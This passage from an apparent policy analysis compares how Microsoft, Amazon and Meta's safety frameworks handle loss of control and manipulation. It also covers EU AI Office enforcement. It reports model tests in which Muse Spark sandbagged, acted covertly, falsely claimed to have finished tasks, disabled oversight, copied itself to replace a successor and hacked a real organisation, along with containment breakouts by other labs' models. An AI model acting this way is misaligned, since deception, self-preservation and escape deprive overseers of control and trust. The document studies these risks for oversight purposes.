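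Microsoft also weakened a commitment in the revision. In 2025 it committed to discussing improvements to the framework every six months. It now does so at least every twelve months, a change it attributes to "regulatory obligations". The Code calls for a yearly review, so the new schedule complies, but in this case regulation gave Microsoft a reason to do less than it had volunteered to do.

Microsoft also changed the framework's scope. It now screens any model covered by the frontier rules of the AI Act or the two state laws, which lowers the automatic trigger from 10^26 operations to the AI Act's 10^25.

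### Two risks without thresholds

Microsoft kept its four risk levels, from low to critical, for the three older capabilities. A model is a medium CBRN risk if it gives someone with a relevant PhD some help developing a known threat. It is a high risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general science education, or helps an expert develop and deliver a new threat. It is critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill. Microsoft must reduce a high or critical model's risk to medium or below before releasing it.

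For loss of control and manipulation, Microsoft gives a short paragraph for each instead of defining levels. It says it is researching how to evaluate models for the risk before deployment and "setting appropriate risk acceptance criteria". The two paragraphs are identical apart from the name of the risk. Under manipulation, Microsoft adds that persuasion risks often come from how people deploy a model, and that it forbids customers from using its generative AI services to misinform or manipulate people.

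This gap affects much of the framework, because Microsoft promises to use the thresholds to score every model from low to critical on each tracked capability, and to add security and safeguards according to the score. It can't do that for a capability with no thresholds. Microsoft also makes a general promise to pause development if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, but it doesn't say what would count as sufficient for a manipulative model.

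Microsoft has not published the measurable tiers that the Code requires for the two new risks, or any other criteria for them. If the public document were the whole framework, it would not meet the requirements for half of the risks the Code lists.

The older thresholds may also need work. Microsoft calls them "qualitative" and says it chose them for flexibility, but it gives no test or score for phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on similarly vague words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

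### The first screening step

As in 2025, Microsoft screens models with general benchmarks before it tests them for dangerous capabilities. The new version lists six abilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

It runs these benchmarks several times during development, again before release, and at least every six months for models within the framework's scope. Only a model that performs at the frontier goes on to a "deeper capability assessment", in which testers try to draw out its full abilities by fine-tuning it, improving the prompts and connecting it to useful tools.

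For weapons and cyberattacks, this is a sensible way to save effort, because a model that can't reason about chemistry or write complicated software probably won't help anyone much with a nerve agent or a new exploit.

Microsoft's screening works less well for manipulation, because none of the six benchmarks measures persuasion. A developer could make a model more persuasive by training it to be warm and attentive, without improving its mathematics. Microsoft also screens a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and someone could train a model to write propaganda with far less. The company promises to repeat a deeper assessment after significant fine-tuning that might affect a tracked capability, but this helps only if the model had already been given one.

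The benchmarks partly cover loss of control. They test planning and tool use, which would help a model evade its overseers, but they don't test whether it would resist being shut down.

Microsoft seems aware of the problem. It calls general benchmarks the most useful early indicator "currently" and intends to move towards screening directly for all five capabilities as evaluations mature. Until then, its process could conflict with the Code. If a model trained with more than 10^25 operations had mediocre benchmark scores, Microsoft would skip the deeper assessment, but the Code would normally still require the company to test the model for manipulation.

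### The case for Microsoft

Microsoft can fairly say that the science is at an early stage. METR left the manipulation tier blank in its example framework, and OpenAI published no manipulation tier. It is arguably better for Microsoft to say that the research is unfinished than to make up a number, which would have made its framework look more complete without making anyone safer.

This defence is weaker for loss of control. METR had drafted tiers for AI R&D and sabotage by November 2025, three months before Microsoft's revision, and OpenAI published three tiers for loss of control three months after the revision. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and mostly consisted of research plans, but a company can decide which AI abilities would worry it before it knows how to make them safe. Microsoft already does this for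 critical cyber and CBRN risks.

Microsoft may also have submitted tiers to the AI Office that it didn't publish. This is unlikely for February 2026, because Microsoft wrote in the public document that it was still researching its criteria. It could have finished them later in the year, but no newer version of the framework appears to be public.

The timing also counts in Microsoft's favour, because the AI Office's first-year leniency still applied in February 2026. An incomplete framework was much easier to excuse then than it is in December.

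### What Microsoft has tested

Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, released technical details of a reasoning model in June 2026. These details give some indication of whether work on the new risks had begun. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) covers safety at some length, but nearly all of the tests concern whether the model follows its content rules.

The testers measured how often the model responded safely to sensitive requests in eight categories, including CBRN, cyber harm, and elections and politics, and how often it wrongly refused harmless ones. They also tried about 9,500 "jailbreak" prompts, designed to get around a model's safeguards. The simplest kind worked 4.4% of the time, and attacks that adapted to the model's answers worked 26.8% of the time, about the same as for two Claude models. Red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) also ran more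 than 2,170 multi-turn scenarios.

Microsoft AI put structured tests of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release". The gap therefore extends beyond the two new risks, since the company also published no study of how much the model could help someone build a weapon. The elections category comes closest to covering manipulation, but it measures whether the model handles political requests properly, not whether a long conversation with it would change anyone's vote.

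Microsoft may have had no legal duty to run such tests. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). MAI-Thinking-1 has 34.7 billion active parameters and trained on 33.55 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. That is below the 10^25 threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback. If the total still stayed under the threshold and the Commission didn't designate the model, the safety chapter wouldn't apply.

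However, the model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons, where human raters preferred it 49% of the time and Sonnet 45% of the time. Microsoft opened it to more customers in a public preview in August 2026, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* has no further safety results and refers readers to the technical report.

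Microsoft tested a smaller specialist model far more thoroughly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), dated 27 July, describes a model that finds and fixes software flaws. The company's red team measured its ability to write malware, find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and develop exploits from start to finish. An automated system drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations, and an outside assessor found no critical problems. On its own, the model solved no tasks on ExploitGym, which tests the ability to write working exploits. Microsoft limited access to selected customers.

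The card includes no tests for manipulation or loss of control. Omitting manipulation is understandable, since few people would use a bug-finding tool to influence an election. Loss of control is more relevant because the model works within a system of software agents. The red team examined autonomy and long-term planning, but only to see how the model might use them in cyberattacks.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) mentions the framework's new domain in a passage on AI agents, where it says the company updated the framework "to address loss of control risks". Microsoft describes verified identities for agents there, along with approval steps for sensitive actions and monitoring that lets administrators intervene. These controls might limit the damage from a model that misbehaves, but they don't test whether a model would deceive its overseers. The passage contains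 no results from such tests and no mention of harmful manipulation.

### Amazon's tests of Nova Premier

Amazon published its first evaluation under its framework in July 2025, the month the Code came out. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of what was then the company's most capable model for CBRN, cyber offence and automated AI R&D. It combines benchmarks with work by human experts and concludes that the model was below all three thresholds.

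The CBRN results were more concerning than that conclusion suggests. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, asked the model 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering biological agents. Three experts independently scored each answer. The model answered 78 questions directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

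Nova Premier showed more cybersecurity knowledge than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but was no better at solving 40 hacking challenges. Amazon's security staff also tried to get it to write malware that could evade detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software. They judged that its safeguards withstood these attempts.

For AI R&D, Krishna and colleagues used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that a model must complete alone. METR reviewed six of the attempts and found that each solution either did not work or did clearly worse than the reference solution.

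Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed on a complex goal. Other AI models checked the results for unsafe tool use, attempts to bypass safeguards and disregard for the rules. They flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. Krishna and colleagues attributed the increase to the newer model's more complex behaviour and found, on review, that none of it crossed a threshold. But the only relevant threshold was full automation of AI research, and a model could break many rules without approaching it.

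METR also looked for early signs of sabotage, strategic deception and gaming of the scoring system, and found none. Of the tests either company has published, this comes closest to testing for loss of control, though Amazon doesn't list that risk. An important limitation is that Amazon's content filters were running during the trials. METR recommended repeating some trials with the filters off, in case the model was hiding what it could do.

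### Amazon's tests of Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon's next evaluation came out in January 2026, about six months after the Code. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covered the same three domains, cited the framework of February 2025 and again found the model below every threshold.

The CBRN work was much larger this time. Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants on how much the model helped people plan an attack, and found that it improved the scientific and technical parts of radiological attack plans. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring, but did not publish how much the model had improved the plans. Meta's 2025 framework, METR's example and OpenAI's CBRN tiers all leave out radiological weapons, so a company following any of them could easily have missed this result.

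Nova 2.0 Lite also scored 29% on a difficult test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which expert virologists average 22.1%. Amazon's CBRN threshold is much higher, because it concerns helping non-experts make working weapons.

The model solved 15% of the 40 hacking challenges with guidance, up from 7.5% for Nova Premier. Testers then had it attack realistic company networks, at first alone and later with human help. It had strong theoretical knowledge but gave moderately skilled attackers little help in finding serious new flaws. On the RE-Bench tasks, the model made reasonable plans but got practical details wrong. In one task, it tried out several designs for a language model without training any of them. METR agreed that the model was below the AI R&D threshold, relying mainly on results supplied by Amazon.

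The introduction to the 2026 report mentions "multi-agent stress tests", but Krishna and colleagues give no results from them. They also don't report a new search for sabotage or deception, or the repeat trials that METR had recommended. Amazon therefore published less evidence on loss of control after signing the Code than it had before.

### What Amazon has published since signing

In late October 2025, Amazon stated in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it focused on "three critical risk domains", the same three as before. The report refers readers to Amazon's February 2025 framework for the thresholds. About three months earlier, the company had committed to assessing the Code's four risks.

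Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* describes itself as "a living document", and Amazon promised to revisit it at least once a year. As of December 2026, Amazon does not appear to have published a later version. It also does not appear to have set a threshold for loss of control or harmful manipulation, or described a test for manipulation, in any public model report or statement.

The lack of testing for manipulation before release matters more because of how Amazon sells its models. In the Hiroshima report, Amazon says that Bedrock, the cloud service through which customers use Nova, doesn't store or review their prompts or the model's answers. Amazon does run automated detection and filters. But an influence campaign may consist of thousands of messages that look harmless individually, and a company that keeps no record of conversations will struggle to spot the pattern. Amazon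 would therefore find it hard to use OpenAI's argument for relying on monitoring.

### Why the two companies differ

The table compares what each company has made public on the Code's four risks, with autonomy and AI R&D on a separate row.

| Risk | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Four levels; tests of refusals | One threshold; benchmarks, expert review and a study of nearly 800 people |
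| Cyber offence | Four levels; detailed capability tests of one specialist model | One threshold; hacking challenges and expert testing |
| Autonomy or AI R&D | Four levels; general coding benchmarks | One threshold; RE-Bench, reviewed by METR |
| Loss of control | Listed without a threshold; no direct test | Not listed; METR looked for sabotage and deception in 2025 |
| Harmful manipulation | Listed without a threshold; tests of political refusals only | Not listed; no test |

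Microsoft's framework covers all four risks and Amazon's covers two, but Amazon is ahead on published tests of dangerous capabilities.

Neither company has explained the difference, but the structure of their frameworks may partly explain it. Microsoft can list a capability and set its levels later, so adding one takes little work. Amazon gives every domain a threshold, and its model reports cover each domain in turn. If it added manipulation, readers would expect a threshold and a test result in the next report. On a generous reading, Amazon is waiting until it has something substantive to add, but that would explain a delay of some months better than one of more than a year.

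Amazon may also have written a separate framework for the AI Office and kept it private, as the Code sometimes allows. Anthropic and OpenAI published their compliance documents, but they also had to consider California's law. According to the summary in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), that law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers loss of control. Amazon does not address that risk, which suggests that it believes either that its models fall outside the California law or that its work on automated AI R&D is sufficient.

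It is also unclear whether Amazon has released a model that the safety chapter covers. Nova 2.0 Lite became generally available after the AI Act's duties began in August 2025, and Amazon calls it "frontier-scale", but Krishna and colleagues don't say how much computation was used to train it. If training took more than 10^25 operations, Amazon would normally have needed tiers for all four risks before the release. Otherwise, it may not have broken any commitment. It is equally unclear whether Microsoft has released a covered model, but it added the two risks anyway.

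It seems most likely that Microsoft added the two headings because it was already revising its framework to fit several laws and they were easy to include. Amazon hasn't published a revision, so it may not have made a deliberate decision about manipulation.

Outside pressure on both companies is also weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers in July, including Meta and xAI but not Microsoft or Amazon. A company in the index can expect reviewers to notice a missing threshold and recommend a fix. Microsoft and Amazon mostly answer to the AI Office, which doesn't have to make its concerns public.

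## Meta's 2026 framework

Meta refused to sign the Code, but it added loss of control to its safety framework in a version dated 7 April 2026. It did not add harmful manipulation. Meta also published more specific tests for loss of control than Microsoft or Amazon, which had both signed. Signing therefore can't be the only reason companies widened their lists of risks.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's February 2025 framework, which covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta announced the new version on 8 April 2026, along with Muse Spark, the first model in a new family. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement, called the framework "more rigorous" and presented loss of control as the main addition.

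### How Meta defines loss of control

Meta's 2025 threat scenarios involved human attackers, but the 2026 framework also allows for scenarios without them. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could seriously affect the real world, and have no feasible way of regaining that ability.

The Code's definition of loss of control doesn't require the loss to be permanent. If people lost control of a model for a day and then shut it down, the episode could count under the Code but probably not under Meta's framework.

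Meta doesn't try to list the disasters that could follow. It looks instead at the safeguards that would have to fail first, because its threat modelling suggested that many routes to catastrophe pass through the same few failures. It chose two safeguards:

- Evaluation before release. This could fail if AI development became so fast that new abilities appeared before Meta could test for them, or if a model's behaviour in tests consistently failed to predict its behaviour in use.
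- Monitoring during use. This could fail if a model disabled the systems that monitor it or avoided detection by them.

The advantage of this approach is that a company can measure how well its tests and monitors work, whereas it can't measure the chance of a disaster nobody has foreseen. The weak point is the step from a failed safeguard to a catastrophe. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would "eventually materialize", because an AI system that people could no longer control would not always work as intended. This assumption is reasonable for a very capable model with access to important systems, but less so for a chatbot with few tools.

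The first safeguard treats automated AI R&D as part of loss-of-control risk. Meta had not done this before, although the second draft of the Code had.

### The two-stage test

Meta first checks whether a model has the minimum capabilities that would make loss of control a concern. One of these "capability checkpoints" is the ability to consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. The others are the ability to deliberately change its performance in tests and the ability to carry out a second task that conflicts with its main one. If a model reaches none of the checkpoints, Meta rates the model's risk "moderate or lower" and requires no specific safeguards.

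A model that reaches any of them goes on to harder and more realistic tests. Meta examines whether the model could do the work of one of its senior research engineers, or whether overall AI progress has sped up substantially. Meta treats it as a sign of such a speed-up when models in several fields repeatedly reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' release.

The second stage covers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Meta's example limits are a score of at least 40% on the honesty benchmark MASK and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often an AI agent takes harmful actions to pursue its goal or avoid being replaced. If a model still appears able to contribute substantially to a loss of control, Meta does further threat modelling and prepares safety cases to decide whether the risk is high or critical.

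These limits are generous, since a model could fail to be honest in more than half of the cases on MASK and still pass. Meta says the numbers may change and that they inform an overall judgement, so a model wouldn't necessarily get a worse rating for missing a limit. Still, outsiders can compare a published number with a model's results, which they can't do with the paragraph on loss of control in Microsoft's framework.

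### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rates the model's loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower". The table gives some of the results behind that rating. In the first four rows, a higher score is more worrying.

| Test | Meta's reference point | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | About 50% | 42.9% |
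| Medals in 30 machine-learning competitions | 60% | 15.8% |
| Completing a main task and a hidden one, without monitoring | 60% | 36.2% |
| Completing both tasks, with monitoring | 60% | 8.8% |
| Honesty on MASK | At least 40% | 89.1% |
| Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | At most 50% | 47.7% |

The software test used tasks longer than one hour, although the framework's checkpoint is two hours. This seems fair, since a model that fails more than half of the shorter tasks is unlikely to complete longer ones consistently. The machine-learning result was much further from Meta's reference point. Muse Spark had 24 hours for each competition but submitted its work after about four hours on average.

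On a plain reading, Muse Spark reached one of the framework's other checkpoints, because it could deliberately do badly on tests of chemical and biological knowledge when Meta instructed it to. Meta found that a simple monitor caught this more than 90% of the time, and it did not find sufficient evidence that the model underperformed on purpose without being told to. The low rating therefore depends partly on the monitor working, not only on the model lacking the ability.

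On the Agentic Misalignment test, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, just under Meta's 50% limit. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 51.4%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Meta published the limit on the day it announced the model, so it probably knew roughly what the score was. This doesn't prove that Meta chose the limit to fit the score, but a 50% limit isn't very demanding when two competitors' models scored zero. Meta pointed out that the test was about future uses, because Muse Spark could not act as an agent in the Meta AI app.

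Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, reported that Muse Spark acted covertly in 8% of cases on average, and in up to 30% when given impossible coding tasks, which it falsely claimed to have finished. In scenarios that gave it strong reasons to resist its developers, it tried to disable oversight at what Meta calls "significant rates". It also often copied itself to another server and replaced the model that was due to succeed it. Meta discounted these last results because the scenarios were simple and artificial and lacked realistic monitoring.

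Apollo also found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had studied. The model often wrote that it was behaving honestly because it was being tested, so Apollo could not tell how much good results reflected genuine alignment. In a follow-up, Meta found that awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch.

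These findings are consistent with the rating, which depends on capabilities and tendencies together. But they suggest that Muse Spark got its low rating more because it lacked certain abilities than because it could be relied on to accept control.

### Results for later models

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, and finds that it stays within the same risk thresholds. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) also keeps the "moderate or lower" rating for loss of control. By then, the rate of harmful actions on the Agentic Misalignment test had fallen from 47.7% to 1.1%, and honesty on the MASK benchmark had risen to 95.7%.

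Muse Spark 1.1 also became more capable in ways that matter for loss of control. Its average score on a test of how well a model understands and works around the limits of its environment rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. Better behaviour is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of safety in a model that understands its situation better, because such a model may also be better at recognising tests.

The two-hour checkpoint may already be out of date. In October 2026 Meta released a stronger model, which *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as trained on long-running tasks and tested on long software projects. It can very probably complete two-hour tasks. If so, the first stage no longer rules it out, and its rating depends on the harder tests.

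Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said at launch whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If it did, other people could run the model on their own computers, where Meta's monitors, the second of its two safeguards, couldn't observe it.

### What Meta left out

The framework separately lists "emerging" outcomes, which Meta thinks could be catastrophic but can't yet assess rigorously. Radiological and nuclear weapons are on this list, so Meta sets no thresholds for them. Like OpenAI and METR, Meta argues that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the materials. It gives no separate argument for radiological weapons, although Amazon had found in January that a model could help people plan radiological attacks.

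The list also includes AI systems that operate physical machinery, such as swarms of drones, and two further ways of losing control. People could become so dependent on AI that they can no longer understand or override its decisions, or containment could fail, letting a model get outside the boundaries its developer has set.

In August 2026, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's disclosure that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked a real organisation. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page attributes the internet access to a misconfigured test environment. The incident shows that containment can fail through an ordinary mistake, which neither of Meta's two formal loss-of-control outcomes directly covers. It isn't good evidence that the model was resisting its developers, because the test was meant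 to measure hacking ability.

Meta's framework does not even include manipulation in its list of emerging outcomes. This is surprising because the list is for risks that companies don't yet know how to test properly, and Microsoft and OpenAI gave that as their reason for naming manipulation without setting a threshold.

The framework comes closest to covering political influence campaigns in its outcome on large-scale scams, which Meta kept from 2025. Under that outcome, Meta looks for abilities that include creating and managing tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts. An influence campaign could also use that ability, but Meta considers it only in connection with fraud.

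Meta runs some related tests outside the framework. It found that, without the app's additional safeguards, Muse Spark gave sycophantic answers 62.9% of the time, more often than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. It also tested for ideological bias and reported that the model did very well. But neither test measures how well the model can persuade people, because a model can flatter people without changing their minds, and a politically balanced model can still write effective propaganda on request.

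### Would manipulation meet Meta's criteria?

Meta's framework still covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta has not published an assessment of manipulation against these four criteria, so the reasoning here is not Meta's own. Suppose a hostile government uses a model to hold personalised conversations with millions of voters in the week before a close national election, and changes the result.

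The outcome seems plausible in Meta's sense, which requires a causal path and at least one scenario that testers can simulate. Researchers can measure people's voting intentions before and after a conversation with a model, much as Google DeepMind measured attitudes in its study. Estimating the effect on a whole election is much harder, but Meta's threat scenarios for biological weapons require a similar inference from test results to a real attack.

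If manipulation changed the result of an election, the change of government wouldn't be a catastrophe by itself, but it could be if it led to war or the end of free elections. Manipulation could also cause large financial losses, for example if convincing personal messages set off a run on several banks. Meta counts "significant financial loss" as serious enough for its cyber outcomes, so a bank run that caused similar losses should be serious enough too.

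The scenario is very likely net new, which under Meta's test means that no one could achieve the outcome at the same scale and cost without general-purpose AI. Governments already spread propaganda, but without such AI, holding millions of individual conversations in a week would require an enormous number of skilled staff.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet. A gradual change in public opinion would fail it, because the harm is slow and other people have time to respond. But an election is decided on a particular day, and the result may be practically irreversible even if investigators later prove there was a manipulation campaign. Manipulating a high-stakes decision-maker, the Code's other kind of target, fits the criterion better. If a model helped convince a head of government that an attack was under way, the harm could be immediate and permanent.

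Meta's criteria are therefore a fair reason to exclude slow, diffuse manipulation, but not to exclude manipulation altogether. Meta acknowledges that harms that "unfold gradually" can be serious and says it handles them through other safety processes.

Meta was also more flexible about loss of control. It admits that nobody may be able to foresee when the resulting harm would occur, which makes the last criterion difficult to apply, so it focused on safeguards. It could treat manipulation similarly, for example by asking whether a model would leave social media companies unable to detect influence campaigns. Meta is unusually well placed to study this because it runs several of the largest social networks.

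### Similarities to the Code

Some of Meta's text on reviewing the framework is very close to the Code's rules. Meta promises to update the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence to it has been "materially undermined". Each update must consider Meta's models now and over the next 12 months. The Code's rule on yearly reviews contains all of these elements.

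Meta's definition of loss of control also uses the Code's three verbs, "direct, modify or shut down", and adds "contain". So many matching details are unlikely to be a coincidence. Meta's writers had probably read the Code or a document based on it. Google DeepMind had already used similar review conditions and the same three verbs, so Meta may have borrowed from Google DeepMind rather than directly from the Code.

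Borrowing the Code's wording would make sense for Meta, because it would help Meta show the AI Office how its measures compare with the Code's. Meta also says it will publish each updated version of its framework in full, whereas the Code only requires signatories to publish summaries in some cases.

But similar wording about reviews doesn't show that Meta added loss of control because of the Code's list of risks. A company can copy a review clause with almost no effort, and if Meta had followed the list, its framework should also have included manipulation. Meta doesn't credit the Code in its change log, whereas Microsoft does in its log and xAI does in its footnotes.

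Lawmakers outside the EU were also paying attention to loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, cited California's new law and a US Senate bill as well as the EU's rules. Any of these could have influenced Meta.

Meta's framework also sets a higher computing threshold than the AI Act. It automatically covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. This threshold could miss some very capable models, since Meta claims it could match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick model with less than a tenth of the computing (Fortune, 2026). A second test covers such models based on their expected capabilities in the framework's risk domains, but those domains don't include manipulation.

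### Stricter and looser terms

Meta loosened some of its rules in the same revision that added loss of control to its list of risks, so the longer list doesn't by itself make the framework stricter. The change log records both changes.

| Term | February 2025 | April 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main standard for high or critical risk | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | The model could "substantially contribute to" one | Stricter |
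| Models covered | Those more capable than the most advanced models | Those likely to be more capable in a risk domain, or trained with at least 10^26 operations | Broader |
| Response to critical risk | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Looser |
| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Looser |

The first change is an important improvement. Under the old standard, a model had to "uniquely enable" an attack, so a company could avoid the threshold by arguing that a competitor's model could give the same help. The new standard only requires the model to be a material factor.

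The change from "Stop" is partly one of wording. In 2025 Meta promised to stop development only if it could not reduce a critical risk, so it could always add safeguards and continue. The new framework still allows development to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". But Meta no longer explicitly promises to stop, and it decides what level of risk is acceptable.

Meta immediately used the new rule for high-risk models. It judged that Muse Spark would probably reach the high threshold for chemical and biological risks without safeguards, so it added filters and monitoring and released the model.

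How strict "with mitigations" is depends on what Meta accepts as sufficient. In the framework's example for biological weapons, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers attack its safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions under attack and still meet the example minimum. Muse Spark scored 98% without attacks, but a future model could score much lower and still meet the 80% minimum.

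Meta also added obligations largely unrelated to its list of risks. It now publishes a safety report for each major release, names the two executives responsible for risk decisions, and promises to protect employees who report in good faith that the company has broken its own rules. Outsiders know how close Muse Spark came to the limit on Agentic Misalignment only because of these safety reports.

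## Enforcement and the work on manipulation in 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It first used that power three weeks later, questioning developers about subjects such as security, outside evaluation and copyright. None of the questions reported so far was about manipulation or how companies choose which risks to assess.

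### What the Commission can now do

The Commission acts through the AI Office, which can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Office can test a model itself if a company's documents are insufficient or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can bring in independent experts for these tests and ask for access to the model's source code.

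The European Commission says that in serious cases the AI Office can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

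The AI Office can use these powers to enforce the Act, but not the Code. Suppose Microsoft, which has published no threshold for manipulation, had released a model that the safety chapter covers. The Office could demand Microsoft's internal test results, run its own study of whether people change their opinions after talking to the model, and then order Microsoft to reduce the risk. But it couldn't fine Microsoft simply for breaking Measure 4.1, the Code's rule on risk tiers, because that rule is voluntary. It would have to show that Microsoft had failed to assess and mitigate a systemic risk, as Article 55 requires, or had refused to cooperate. A missing tier would be good evidence of such a failure, though probably not enough by itself.

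Most disagreements probably won't get that far. The Commission says its "first tool of choice" is "technical compliance dialogues", private discussions with providers about how they assess and mitigate risks. It had held them for a year before August and said it would continue and, if anything, intensify them. A company could therefore agree to add a manipulation tier without the public hearing about it.

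### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its new powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower number for the unit that evaluates models.

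The Code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. The team of 36 would then have between two and seven people per company. Each company's model reports have to cover at least four risks. The team could probably read those reports carefully, but it couldn't repeat many of the tests.

Staff expertise may matter as much as staff numbers. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". The unit can also get help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Cybersecurity expertise is useful for checking a company's hacking tests, but a good manipulation test is closer to a psychology experiment. The AI Office can hire outside experts to check manipulation tests, so the shortage of expertise may not be permanent.

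Mätzler notes that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The adviser appears to be Professor Abate, whom the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes as known for work on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. Whistleblowers could be particularly valuable on manipulation, since an employee would know whether a company had run any tests before calling the risk acceptable.

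Several civil society groups think the EU still depends too much on what companies report about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament also signed it. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' evaluation results, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary.

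### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Companies have to answer. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

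Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that, according to a Commission spokesman, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Probably fewer had to answer detailed questions about safety. Euractiv reported that the Commission had asked the 30 or so companies about copyright and sent leading developers questions on security and safety. Mätzler similarly writes that only providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

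Euractiv's interview with Virkkunen gives the best account of the safety questions. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies stop people, or AI systems, from stealing their models
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The Commission did not name the recipients at the time. Mondaq (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as reported recipients, and said the AI Office had also asked how the companies test for cybersecurity risks, prevent models from taking unsanctioned actions and respond when a model breaches containment. In October, Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear from these accounts whether Microsoft, Amazon, xAI or Meta had to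 answer the safety questions.

The questions followed two incidents that came to light in July. OpenAI's models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had gained access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. Euronews reported that both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, that the AI Office found these insufficient, and that legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied. The Act might not apply because the incidents happened during testing, while many of its duties concern models on the EU market.

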